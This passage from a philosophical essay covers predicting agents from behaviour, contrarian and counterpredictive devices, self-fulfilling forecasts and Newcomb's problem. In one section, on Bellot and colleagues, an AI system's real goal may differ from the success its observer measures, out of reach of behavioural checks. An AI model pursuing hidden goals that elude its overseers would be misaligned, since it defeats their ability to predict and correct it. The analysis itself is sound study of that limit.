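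After each input, the observer can also update the attributed beliefs by a version of Bayes' rule, assuming that the system hasn't succeeded yet, and the result is still a permissible attribution. Sensible changes in the attributed beliefs therefore don't distinguish agents from lecterns either.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a less technical companion paper, McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for tests like that of Orseau and colleagues. They also insist that the mechanical and goal-based descriptions are two explanations of the same behaviour, not competing hypotheses. This is a fair criticism of treating 70% as the probability of some hidden fact, but the calculation still works as a comparison of descriptions. The lectern's goal has to specify everything the lectern does, so it is no shorter than a description of the lectern as a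 device, and a program that favours short descriptions would not favour it. The theorem rules out a test that accepts any goal, and shows that the observer must prefer some goals to others.

McGregor and colleagues can't yet say which attributions are better, but they suspect the answer depends on the limits on what a system can remember or compute. For someone with no memory, tossing a coin can be the only fully rational way to pursue a goal. In one of their examples, a driver needs to take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always turns off, she takes the first exit, and if she never does, she misses them all. Her best policy is to turn off with probability 1/2 at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

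Kagan and colleagues think any account of agency must consider a system's inner workings, including how much it remembers. They point out that the best poker player may lose through bad luck, and that very different mechanisms can produce the same outward behaviour. They divide systems into three classes. A Class I system, such as a simple thermostat, reacts to its present input. A Class II system also has a memory, but transforms its input by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule changes with the system's activity. If *T* is the present rule and *R* the response, the next rule is *G*(*T*, *R*). They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

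Their own demonstrations, however, rely on behaviour. They simulated an electrical component with a memory and plotted its output against a repeating input, which gave a loop that retraced itself. When they added a mechanism that adjusted the component's sensitivity, the loop drifted. The poker player and the drifting loop therefore show that a short record of behaviour can mislead, but they don't show that behaviour under all possible inputs would. The line between the two higher classes also depends on how one describes the system. The adaptation rule *G* never changes, so one could count *T* as part of the system's memory and call the whole system Class II.

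### Predicting an agent from what it has done

The observer that McGregor and colleagues imagine knows what the system would do after any series of inputs, but real observers have usually watched a system only in some circumstances. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well such an observer can predict an agent in a new situation. They generously assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and chooses whatever it expects to bring the best result. They also assume that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its choices are correct in the situation where the observer watched it, and that the observer knows how the agent measures success.

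The example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Suppose the observer has seen the results of both, and that 40% of patients had a certain level of blood pressure. At that level, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. Now the system has to treat people who take another drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at that level. The observer can't be sure the system will choose treatment 1, despite its better results, because the observer has never seen how the other 60% of patients would respond at this level and doesn't know what the system believes about them.

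Patients at the observed level contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to treatment 1's advantage across all patients. The unknown 60% could raise or lower this by up to 0.6, so the system's estimate of the difference in expected success could lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues give two complete models of the patients that fit everything the observer has seen. In one, treatment 1 would now work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%, while in the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%.

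In a simple case like this, the observer can be sure that the agent will reject option *b* in favour of option *a* only if

P*ₐ*(*z*, success) − P*_b*(*z*, success) > 1 − P*_b*(*z*)

where *z* is the condition that the new situation imposes on everyone, and the subscripts show which option the agent took when the observer was watching. The known advantage has to exceed the share of cases in which the observer didn't see the condition. Here 0.2 is less than 0.6, so no prediction is possible. If 90% of the earlier patients had been at the same level, an advantage of just over 0.1 would have been enough. Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of bound is exact, so no cleverer analysis of the same data could do better. They call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one of its options, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

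Without the generous assumptions, the observer can infer even less. If the system's beliefs about the original patients may be slightly wrong, the range widens, in one calculation to between −0.55 and 0.88. The observer cannot rule out anything from behaviour if the system's real goal could be unrelated to the success that the observer measures, or if the system learns that something about the patients has changed and the observer has no idea how. The observer also cannot tell from behaviour whether the system thinks it is being fair, meaning that it would expect the same result for a patient if that patient had belonged to a different group.

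These limits apply to an observer who has only watched the agent. They don't affect the Martians, who know the agent's inner workings, and may not affect someone who has its complete policy. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can reliably handle a wide enough range of long tasks in an environment it can fully observe, its policy encodes a model of that environment. A record of past behaviour covers only part of that policy.

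If a rival bakery opens next to the station, the shopkeeper is in the watcher's position. She may know exactly what her customer likes and still be unable to predict whether he will come in, because nothing she has seen him do in ten years depended on his opinion of the rival's bread. Bellot and colleagues show that watching an agent under several different conditions tightens the bounds, so she could learn more by closing for a morning and seeing where he goes.

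## A device that does the opposite of what is predicted

Nozick's Martians never tell the stockbroker what they expect him to do. If they did, he might do something else, out of irritation or to prove a point, and so seem to escape their ability to predict him. A very simple machine can also act contrary to a prediction it receives, although some philosophers have thought that this possibility reveals something important about human choice.

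In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (2025), Takács adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Holton to describe a device that does the opposite of what is predicted. A box has a blue light and a red light, and at noon it will switch on one of them. At 11:59, a predictor that knows every law of nature and every detail of the box has to press a blue or red button to match the light it expects. But each button switches on the light of the other colour.

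Let *P* be the forecast and *A* be what the box does, with 0 for blue and 1 for red. The box follows the rule *A* = 1 − *P*. The forecast is right only if *P* = *A*, which would require *P* = 1 − *P*, or *P* = 1/2. But the buttons only allow a forecast of 0 or 1, so the forecast will be wrong whichever button the predictor presses, although nothing about the box is random or hard to understand.

The box is plainly a mechanism. Its wiring explains everything it does, and crediting it with a wish to be contrary would add nothing to the explanation. So defying prediction can't be what makes something an agent. It doesn't protect the box from control either. The predictor can't announce a true forecast, but it can still choose which light comes on. To turn on the red light, it only has to press the blue button, just as a parent can get a contrary child to wear a coat by forbidding it.

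Whether the forecast is false depends on what the buttons mean. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, points out that pressing a button counts as a prediction only because someone interprets it as one. If everyone agreed that the blue button meant "red", the same box would do what was predicted every time. A contrary person would understand the new code and still defy the forecast. He would also defy one that came in a letter, in another language or as a knowing smile. By Bennett's unity condition, the variety of forms he responds to, unlike the failure of the forecasts, is a good reason to credit him with a goal.

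### Scriven's contrarian

The modern debate began with a bolder claim, that some choices are unpredictable even if nobody announces a forecast. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) imagined a predictor who infers from a body of information which of several options a person will choose. The person wants to prove the predictor wrong, has the same information, and can work out what it implies before choosing.

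If the information implies that the person will choose the first option, he will work this out, realise that the predictor expects it, and choose another, making the implication false. Scriven concluded that the information must either contain an error or imply nothing about the choice, so the predictor can't rationally infer what the person will do. He thought this was worse for the predictor than having to keep a prediction secret, because a secret prediction has still been made.

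The argument applies only if surprising the predictor is worth more to the person than the difference between his best and worst options. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 7 to him, and he gains 4 more by surprising the predictor. If the predictor expects the better option, he will take the worse one, because 7 + 4 is more than 10. If surprise is worth only 2, he will take the better option even when he knows the predictor expects it. For most people, most of the time, surprise is worth too little to change their choice, and Scriven accepted that much of their behaviour is predictable.

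Despite his title, Scriven thought that computers could also be unpredictable in this way, since one could easily program a computer to be contrary. He also thought that such choices had causes and that one could explain them fully afterwards, and he concluded that determinism doesn't imply predictability.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in the proof. To predict the contrarian, the predictor has to work out what he will calculate, and the contrarian has to work out what the predictor has calculated. They may not both be able to finish. Suppose each needs to do more steps of calculation than the other does. Then at most one of them can finish. If the predictor can do 1,000 steps and the contrarian 900, the predictor finishes and the contrarian never learns the forecast, so he can't reliably defy it. If the numbers are reversed, the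 predictor has no forecast and can only guess.

Scriven's proof needs both the predictor and the contrarian to finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that this predictor was too slow, and if the contrarian runs out of time, the predictor need not fail at all. Lewis and Richardson accepted that for every predictor there could be a contrarian who escapes it. It doesn't follow that a single contrarian could escape every predictor, because there could also be a predictor for each contrarian that predicts him correctly. Giving the contrarian unlimited time wouldn't help, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and the two might never finish calculating.

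This is a good reply to Scriven, but it doesn't apply to the box with two lights. The box has no calculation to finish, because it only waits for someone to press a button. Lewis and Richardson agreed that a person who hears a forecast in time can defy it.

### Predicting from outside the world and from inside it

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, returned to forecasts that the predicted system can discover. They distinguished external prediction, by an observer outside the universe, from embedded prediction, by a part of the universe. Let *U*₀ be the complete state of a deterministic universe at some early time. A machine in this universe makes a forecast *P*, and something else later does *A*. Both events follow from *U*₀ by the laws of nature:

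*P* = *g*(*U*₀)

*A* = *h*(*U*₀)

An external observer has to produce a forecast *P*\* such that *P*\* = *A*. This gives three equations in three unknowns, *P*, *A* and *P*\*, so the observer can always find the answer. The embedded machine has to make *P* = *A*, which gives three equations in only two unknowns. The first two equations already determine *P* and *A*, so whether the third also holds depends on the details of that universe.

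Suppose the machine faces the box and presses blue by default when it can't find a right answer. Then *P* = 0 and *A* = 1, and the external observer correctly forecasts *P*\* = 1. Rummens and Cuypers point out that the machine can also know that it is about to press blue and that the red light will come on. But it can't register this knowledge by pressing red, because then the blue light would come on.

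This shows that, contrary to Scriven, the information does imply what will happen, even though the predictor can't announce the prediction without making it false.

The contrast between inside and outside is slightly misleading, however, because what matters is whether the forecast affects the event. A second machine in the same universe could write "red" on a piece of paper, seal it in an envelope and be right. An external observer who could somehow reach in and press a button would be wrong. Rummens and Cuypers recognise this when they discuss astronomy. An astronomer's calculations have some tiny gravitational effect on Jupiter, but the astronomer can safely ignore it when predicting the planet's orbit.

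They also doubt that unpredictability has much to do with freedom, since a mindless machine can be unpredictable in this way. And if someone predicts that a man will help his neighbour fix a shed, and he sees no good reason not to, it is hard to see how the prediction makes him less free.

### Whether the predictor lacks information

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argued that an all-knowing predictor couldn't exist inside the world. The title refers to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every particle, and could therefore see the whole future.

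In Newton's physics, even a complete list of everything that has happened doesn't determine what happens next, because something not on the list might interfere. One would also have to know that the list was complete, and Ismael argues that no amount of observation from inside the world could establish that. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, nothing travels faster than light. A flash that will reach the box an hour from now is one light-hour away, farther than Jupiter, and no signal from it can have reached the predictor. There are always more possible influences on an event than any earlier forecast of it could have taken into account.

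This shows that a predictor inside the world can't be certain of everything, but it doesn't explain why the predictor gets the box wrong. The predictor needs to know only how the box's wiring works and that nothing is likely to disturb it. Dorst makes a similar objection in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. A predictor that couldn't know the total state of the world might still guess it correctly, and a correct guess would work just as well in the calculation. Dorst also imagines a world like Conway's Game of Life with clearly marked edges, where an inhabitant might travel around and piece together the state of every cell, but the box would still do the opposite of what either predictor predicted.

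Dorst concludes that the laws of nature are only summaries of everything that ever happens. On this view, a predictor that will be proved wrong can't have known the true laws, because they depend partly on its mistake. The puzzle doesn't seem to require such a strong claim. A predictor that knew the laws perfectly would still have only two buttons to press, and either would give the wrong answer. Dorst mentions Garrett and Joaquin's argument that the impossibility needs no further explanation, and they seem to be right about the box.

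Ismael also gives a simpler diagnosis, which holds up better. Every causal route from the past to the lights passes through the predictor's forecast. To work out which light will come on, the predictor first has to work out what it will predict, and that changes what it ought to predict. If someone else presses the button, the predictor doesn't have this problem.

### The halting problem and self-prediction

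In *The Paradox of Predictability*, the philosopher Victor Gijsbers traced the difficulty to a theorem that Alan Turing proved about computers. Some programs stop and others run for ever, such as one whose task is to print the final digit of pi (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Turing asked whether any procedure could examine a program and always determine whether it would stop, a question now called the halting problem.

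Suppose a procedure could determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Someone could then write a program that applies the procedure to its own text, runs forever if the procedure predicts that it will stop, and stops if the procedure predicts that it will run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist. The result also applies to physical systems that can act as computers. Moore designed an imaginary pinball machine in which the arrangement of the bumpers determines what the ball computes, and the computation ends when the ball leaves the box. No procedure can determine, for every arrangement, whether the ball will ever leave.

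According to Takács, Gijsbers concluded that a predictor can fail even if it is outside the universe and never reveals its forecast. Suppose the predictor uses an algorithm that a machine inside the universe can also run. The machine applies the algorithm to its own description and then does the opposite of the result. The predictor will either be wrong about this machine or never reach an answer.

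This is correct, but it doesn't show that the machine is unpredictable to every predictor. A different predictor could simulate the machine step by step, including its copy of the algorithm, and see what it does. So every algorithm has some machine it can't predict, which is close to what Lewis and Richardson had already conceded to Scriven.

The halting problem also concerns what will happen over an unlimited time. Syrakos notes that one can, in principle, predict a program's state after a trillion steps by running them, but one may be unable to find out whether it will ever do a certain thing. The box, by contrast, has to light up at noon, and anyone who knows which button the predictor will press can say which light will come on. Takács reports a related complaint by Rummens, who replied that Gijsbers had described an artificial mathematical construction with no bearing on human agents.

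Takács sides with Gijsbers and argues that the problem really comes from self-prediction. She imagines a man called Peter, whose brain works as predictably as a computer. He calculates what he will decide later and reads the answer on a monitor. Reading it changes his brain, so the calculation, which was based on his brain's earlier state, is out of date. The same thing happens if he calculates again and reads the new answer.

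The argument shows only that Peter's forecast may fail. Although reading the forecast will change his brain, it may not change his decision. If the monitor predicts that he will have coffee, and he likes coffee and has no wish to be contrary, he will probably have it. A good forecast could have allowed for the effect of his reading it.

Takács also goes too far in saying that the paradox removes the most formidable obstacle to free will. She defines scientific determinism as the view that one could, in principle, calculate every event in advance. The box may refute that view, but its wiring and the button still fully determine what its lights do. If free will requires an act that no predictor can announce correctly, the box meets that requirement just as Peter does.

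### Forecasts that make themselves true

The box is an extreme case. In general, if someone responds to a forecast *P* by doing *f*(*P*), the forecasts that come true are the solutions of

*P* = *f*(*P*)

For the box, *f*(*P*) = 1 − *P*, and neither 0 nor 1 is a solution. For someone who always does what he is told he will do, *f*(*P*) = *P*, and both are solutions. Rummens and Cuypers call this a fatalist mechanism.

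A forecast can also come true because someone tries to escape it. In the Greek myth, Oedipus hears that he will kill his father and marry his mother. He flees from the couple he believes to be his parents, and so meets his real father on the road. Oedipus wants to defy the forecast, but he doesn't know which actions would make it false.

Many public forecasts predict a quantity, such as a candidate's share of the vote, rather than a choice between two options. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, the social scientist Herbert Simon showed that such a forecast can be public and still be right, as long as a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in how people respond.

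Let *p* be the share of the vote, from 0 to 1, that the pollster announces for the candidate, and let *f*(*p*) be the share the candidate then receives. Since no share can be below 0 or above 1, *f*(0) is at least 0 and *f*(1) is at most 1. If *f*(*p*) never jumps as *p* rises from 0 to 1, it must equal *p* for at least one forecast, and that forecast will come true.

Suppose, for example, that some of a candidate's supporters stay at home when they expect the candidate to do well, so that the share of the vote is 0.6 − 0.3*p*. The self-confirming forecast is the solution of

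*p* = 0.6 − 0.3*p*

which is 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. A pollster who announces 60% will see a result of 42%. One who announces 42% will see about 47%. But if the pollster announces 46%, the candidate will get 46%.

Only one forecast in this example is accurate, and it predicts defeat. A pollster who wanted the candidate to win could announce 30% instead. That forecast would be wrong, but it would change the outcome, because the candidate would then get 51%.

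Scriven objected that voters may not respond gradually, since some may change their minds as soon as a forecast predicts that a candidate will win. Suppose a candidate has 54% support, but a tenth of all voters will desert the candidate if the published forecast is above 50%. The candidate then gets 54% if the pollster announces 50% or less, and 44% if the pollster announces more, so no published forecast can be right. If only 3% of voters would desert, a forecast of 51% would come true, because the candidate would still have a majority without them.

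The objection is sound, but support in a large electorate may not jump sharply. Some people will react to a forecast of 49.9% and others only to one of 50.1%. If support falls steadily from 54% to 44% between those two forecasts, there is a self-confirming forecast at about 49.98%. That forecast would have little practical use, because an error of a tenth of a percentage point would move the result by about five points.

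Scriven also thought that a contrarian could defeat a forecast that gave only odds. If the predictor said that the contrarian would choose from a certain group of options *r*% of the time, he could do so (100 − *r*)% of the time. But because this response changes gradually with the forecast, the predictor can still be right by saying 50%, since the contrarian will then choose from that group 50% of the time. This is the solution *P* = 1/2 that the box with two buttons ruled out. To defeat that forecast too, the contrarian would need a response with a jump in it, such as always choosing from the group when the forecast is exactly 50%.

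### Choosing among true forecasts

Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if announced. Suppose a bank's customers are more likely to withdraw their savings if they expect others to, and that when a respected forecaster announces that a share *p* of them will withdraw, the share who do is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A forecast that nobody will withdraw comes true, and so do forecasts that half will (since 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2) and that all will.

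The forecaster can then decide whether the bank survives and still never be wrong, because the forecaster chooses the forecast and the forecast affects what happens. An accurate record therefore doesn't show that a forecaster has had no influence on events. The customers still have a sensible reason for what they do, since nobody wants to be the last to reach a failing bank.

Ismael describes the purest case, in which someone asks an oracle what answer it is about to display. Any answer will be true, so the oracle can choose the one whose effects it prefers. She thinks a person's decisions work in much the same way. When someone decides to go for a walk, the decision is a forecast that helps make itself true, and evidence about the future doesn't determine what they must decide.

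A predictor inside the world therefore keeps its full power only if it hides its forecast or allows for the reaction to it. Allowing for the reaction won't always yield a true forecast, as the box shows, but it lets the predictor bring about any result that some forecast would cause. It also takes more knowledge. Scriven noted that Simon's pollster has to know both how people would have voted without a forecast and how they will respond to one. Scriven thought a contrary voter who paid for polls to learn the same things could spoil the forecast. A single vote would be enough to falsify an exact count, though seldom a rounded percentage.

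A prediction is hard to keep secret because acting on it can reveal it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver against collisions because of his terrible record. The driver can see that the agent expects him to have another serious accident, and he may drive more carefully as a result. Scriven concluded that in a limited war, a side that has secretly learned to predict its enemy should wait to use this knowledge until it can gain a great deal at once, because the enemy may then realise it is being predicted and start choosing at random.

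## Newcomb's problem: a predictor that acts on its forecast

Scriven's insurance agent revealed his forecast by acting on it. In Newcomb's problem the predictor also acts on its forecast, but nobody can see what it did until the agent has chosen. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and Robert Nozick, who also came up with the Martian example, published it in 1969.

A woman has two boxes in front of her. The open one contains $1,000, and the closed one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor that is almost always right about such choices has already predicted what she will do. It put the million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box. It left the box empty if it predicted that she would take both or choose at random, so tossing a coin won't help her. She knows all of this when she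 chooses.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The argument for one box

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever choice she makes, and each extra dollar is worth the same to her. Her average winnings are then

one box: 1,000,000*p*

both boxes: 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*

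Taking one box is worth more than taking both if 2,000,000*p* is greater than 1,001,000. This is true when *p* is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. If it is right 90% of the time, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. At 99%, the figures are $990,000 and $11,000.

The calculation gives the amount of money she should expect to have for each choice, given that she has made it. According to evidential decision theory, she should make the choice with the highest expected amount.

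The argument is more vivid if she can first play as many rounds as she likes with toy money. She might reach for one box and then grab both at the last moment, or make up a sentence and let the number of letters in it decide. Whatever she tries, the closed box is full when she takes it alone and empty when she takes both. After a hundred rounds, she would probably feel that she could decide what was in the box. It would be odd for her to ignore that experience when she plays for real money.

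### The argument for both boxes

The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and nothing she does now will change what is in it. If the million is there, taking both boxes gives her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. Let *q* be the probability that the closed box is full. The expected value in dollars is 1,000,000*q* for taking only the closed box and 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 for taking both, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is. A friend who could see into the closed box would tell her to take both, whether it was full or empty.

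This kind of reasoning, which game theorists call dominance, can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on whether he passes. Many one-boxers say the two-boxer makes the same mistake, since the box is much more likely to be full if she takes it alone.

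Nozick thought that a difference in probability was not enough to justify a choice. In a letter printed in Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), he imagined a man who doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene responsible also makes people inclined to scholarship. The son slightly prefers an academic career to professional baseball, but chooses baseball because scholars are more likely to have the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the son's career can't change who his father is. Under causal decision theory, a choice is judged only by its effects, which avoids this mistake.

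Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine with a solution, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Newcomb would have taken one. Philosophers lean towards taking both. According to figures quoted in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, 31% of those surveyed in 2009 favoured both boxes and 21% favoured one. Among 31 specialists in decision theory, 19 favoured both and 8 favoured one.

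One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so clever. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was not in the box when they chose. The predictor had reserved it for people who choose irrationally. Lewis admitted that this reply would not persuade a one-boxer, who need never accept that someone can foreseeably get rich by being irrational. If a predictor promised the million only to people who made the choice that evidential decision theory counts as irrational, that choice would become the best way to expect a million. Evidential decision theory would then count it as rational, so the predictor could not keep the promise. Lewis concluded that the argument was a standoff.

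### Who controls whom

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov wrote to the magazine that he would take both boxes without hesitation. He thought a person who took only one would get the money but would be "a slave". He wanted to gamble on his own free will, although he expected the predictor to foresee this and leave the box empty. On this view, the predictor has already forecast the chooser's behaviour as if she were a device, and all she can do is protest by taking both boxes. Her protest doesn't make her less predictable, since the predictor identifies two-boxers as reliably as one-boxers.

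Perhaps the predictor, rather than the chooser, is the mere mechanism in the strategic sense. It follows a fixed rule, which the chooser knows, and it acts on a forecast that reliably matches her choice. She can therefore get a million dollars out of it by taking one box. Whether this description is fair depends on what counts as control.

In the causal sense, a person controls something if her action would change it, as turning a dial changes the heating. The woman in front of the boxes has no such control over the forecast or the money inside, because both were fixed before she chose.

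She controls the contents of the box in the evidential sense if her choice changes what she should expect to find there. Leslie (1991) imagined a universe with two halves, in which a person in one half has an exact double in the other. If the person throws a stone, so does the double. Someone who wants a bird killed in the other half need only throw a stone the right way in their own. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and held that, although it is not true causation, it is just as good for ensuring that things get done.

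But the son who gives up scholarship also seems to have evidential control over who his father was. Evidential theorists can reply that he already knows he would like to be a scholar. If the gene works by producing that wish, the wish has already given him the unwelcome evidence about his father, and choosing baseball won't change it.

Another case is harder for them. An honest predictor sends a homeowner a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner would pay on receiving the letter. An owner who gets the letter and pays can be sure the house has no termites, so paying is good news, but it does nothing to keep termites away. Suppose termites infest one house in a hundred and cost the owner $1,000,000. Owners who would pay lose $10,990 on average, while those who would refuse lose $10,000, because the first group gets the letter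 whenever the house is sound and the second only when it is infested.

The policy-based sense of control, which concerns the procedure by which a person decides, works for both the letter and the boxes. Two calculators given the same sum show the same total because the same arithmetic determines both, although neither affects the other. Similarly, the predictor works out what the woman's procedure will choose, and she later makes that choice by following the procedure herself. The Alignment Forum's article *Newcomb's Problem* describes a family of theories on which she should decide as though she were choosing the procedure's output. If that output is to take one box, she finds the box full. A homeowner's procedure affects how often the letter comes but not how often termites do, so it is better to refuse.

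Some people who accept this view identify the agent with the procedure rather than with any one body that runs it. The procedure can also determine which bodies exist. If a man will have children only if he foresees that his grandchildren would take one box, then no grandchild of his will ever run a procedure that takes both.

This gives the chooser less power than it may seem to. A predictor can tell whether she will take one box without knowing what she would draw on a blank sheet of paper. It may have examined only a simple rule that she shares with thousands of people. That rule determines what is in the box, and most of what makes her a particular person has no influence on it. The predictor knows one of her choices, not everything about her, just as the person who glimpsed the shopping list knew one of the customer's choices.

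Causal decision theorists accept all these correlations but deny that they amount to control. They distinguish an act that is a sign of something good from an act that produces it. If two people who think exactly alike decide separately whether to help each other, one person's choice to help is a sign that the other will help too, but doesn't cause it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this holds even if the predictor is infallible. Someone who takes one box is then certain to get the million, but would still have done better by taking both.

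One-boxers find this last claim baffling, since nobody facing an infallible predictor ever leaves with $1,001,000. They are asking what happens to people who take both boxes, while the causal theorist is asking what would have happened given the actual past, in which the box was full. Both answers are true, but the two sides disagree about which one should guide the choice, and arguing over who is entitled to the word "control" doesn't help settle that.

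They also agree that, before the forecast, a person's way of deciding causally affects what the predictor will do, so a causal theorist can advise her to train herself to take one box. Some of the magazine's readers hoped to do this and then switch to both boxes at the last minute, but Nozick thought they underestimated the predictor. Nozick's Martians only watch the stockbroker, whereas this predictor makes its own behaviour depend on the chooser's, under a rule that it wrote and she had no say in.

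### Two games with different answers

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that there is no real conflict, because the two sides are playing different games. Let *y* be her choice and *g* the predictor's guess. One can split the probability of any combination of the two in either of these ways:

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) × P(*y*)

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y* | *g*) × P(*g*)

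Fearful, the one-boxer, has the first equation in mind. The predictor sets P(*g* | *y*), which is its accuracy, and she sets P(*y*), the probability of each choice. If the predictor is accurate, she should take one box. Realist, the two-boxer, has the second equation in mind. The predictor sets P(*g*), and she sets P(*y* | *g*), which she can make the same for both guesses because she doesn't know what the guess was. She should therefore take both boxes.

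Wolpert and Benford prove that Realist and the predictor can't both have this freedom. Suppose 1,000 people each take both boxes with probability 3/4, and the predictor is right about 90% of those who make each choice. About 750 people take both boxes, and the predictor expected this of 675 of them. Of the 250 who take one box, it wrongly expected 25 to take both. So it expected 700 people to take both boxes, and 96% of them did. Of the 300 it expected to take one, only 25% took both. The choices therefore weren't independent of the guesses, contrary to Realist's assumption. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, a longer version of the paper, calls a game "over-played" if it gives its players more independence than the laws of probability allow. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question has a clear answer once someone specifies which game it is about.

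One defense of taking both boxes is inconsistent because it accepts that the predictor is accurate but denies that people's choices are statistically related to its predictions.

But the proof excludes people who are certain to choose one way, since a choice that never varies can't vary with the guess. Newcomb's problem is about these people, because the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random. Causal decision theorists don't need Realist's assumption either. They can agree that the guess almost always matches the choice and still compare what each choice would yield with the box's contents held fixed.

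Wolpert and Benford's analysis leaves out causation, as their own variation on the problem shows. They point out that the mathematics doesn't require the guess to come before the choice, so the "predictor" could watch the player choose and then fill the box accordingly. The probabilities would be the same, but a causal decision theorist would now take one box, because doing so would cause the million to be put there. If the same probabilities can go with two different answers, the original dispute must have been at least partly about whether causes matter, a question that Wolpert and Benford set aside as controversial and unnecessary.

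### Deliberating when the forecast already exists

Some of Nozick's correspondents thought that a person whose decisions were almost certainly predictable couldn't be making genuine choices. Nozick found this hard to follow, because the predictor seemed to be predicting choices. He also noted that the causes of a belief may work through reasons, so that a person believes only what good arguments support, and the same can be true of decisions. If the woman takes one box because an argument convinces her, a predictor that ignored her deliberation would have had no basis for its forecast. Her deliberation still affects her decision, even if someone else knows how she will decide.

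It is less clear that she can predict herself while she deliberates. Levi (2007) argued in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that she shouldn't assign any probability to her own options. Suppose she prefers option *a* to option *b*, and someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she chooses *a*. She should be willing to pay anything up to $100 for it, because she can choose *a* and collect. If her betting odds show what she believes, she is already certain that she will choose *a*. Then *b* is no longer a serious possibility, so she has nothing left to decide.

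Levi was answering Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* Rabinowicz objected that someone may be willing to take a bet and do *a* together without being willing to take the bet alone. A person who fears that her nerve will fail may well refuse the bet on its own. This seems true of people, but Levi was considering someone who has full control over what she does. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, suspect that much of the dispute is about words, since some philosophers count an intention as a kind of belief about what one will do and others don't. Both camps can accept that a person still deliberating may set aside evidence about what she is likely to choose.

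Newcomb's problem doesn't require the agent to predict herself. To value taking one box, she needs the probability that the closed box is full *if* she takes it alone, not the probability that she will take it alone. The argument for taking both boxes doesn't need that second probability either, because the advantage is $1,000 whatever the chance that the closed box is full. She can be certain that the forecast matches her choice and still have no idea what either is. Lewis made the related point that someone who is still deliberating isn't yet sure what she will do, perhaps because she isn't sure which standard of rationality she will follow.

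She can make the forecast wrong only if she learns it before choosing. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and she decides to take both if she sees the million and only the empty one if she doesn't. Either forecast will then be wrong, as with the two lights. She could do the same with the boxes closed if she could simulate the predictor. As long as she can't, its forecast can be certain without her choice being any less open to her.

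### Richer for being steered

The predictor in Newcomb's problem steers people as well as forecasting their choices. By choosing the prizes and the rule, it uses one-boxers' own wish for money to get them to forgo $1,000, and they end up much richer. The shopkeeper steers people in the same way with her cinnamon buns.

Once the predictor has made its forecast, no prize in the closed box, however large, will persuade a causal decision theorist to leave the open box behind. She takes both, but she is no less predictable than a one-boxer, and if the predictor is 99% accurate, she ends up $979,000 poorer on average. An agent can therefore be hard to steer without being hard to predict.

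The one-boxers' good fortune owes more to the predictor's generosity than to its skill. Let *M* be the prize in the closed box and *T* the money in the open one. Evidential reasoning favours one box whenever

*M* > *T*/(2*p* − 1)

With $1,000 in the open box, a predictor that is right 60% of the time has to offer more than $5,000 in the closed box to get people to take only that one. At 75% accuracy it has to offer more than $2,000, and a perfect predictor needs to offer only $1,001. A more accurate predictor can therefore steer people for less money, and a perfect one can leave a one-boxer only a dollar better off than a two-boxer. Similarly, the customer got rye bread because there was a supermarket next door, not because the shopkeeper was good at predicting him.

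So steering people through their own goals need not harm them, even if the steerer can predict them perfectly. But domination, in Pettit's sense, depends on what a person has the power to do to others, even if they never use it. Newcomb's problem specifies what the predictor did with the boxes, but not whether it could have demanded money instead of offering it, whether the woman could have refused to play, or whether anyone could have held the predictor to its rule. A predictor that dominates her could therefore fill the boxes in exactly the same way as one that doesn't.

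## Chicken, matching pennies and threats against a player who foresees your move

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has nothing to gain or lose from the choice it foresees. When the predictor is a player with its own payoffs, foresight may help it, help both players or leave it worse off, depending on the game.

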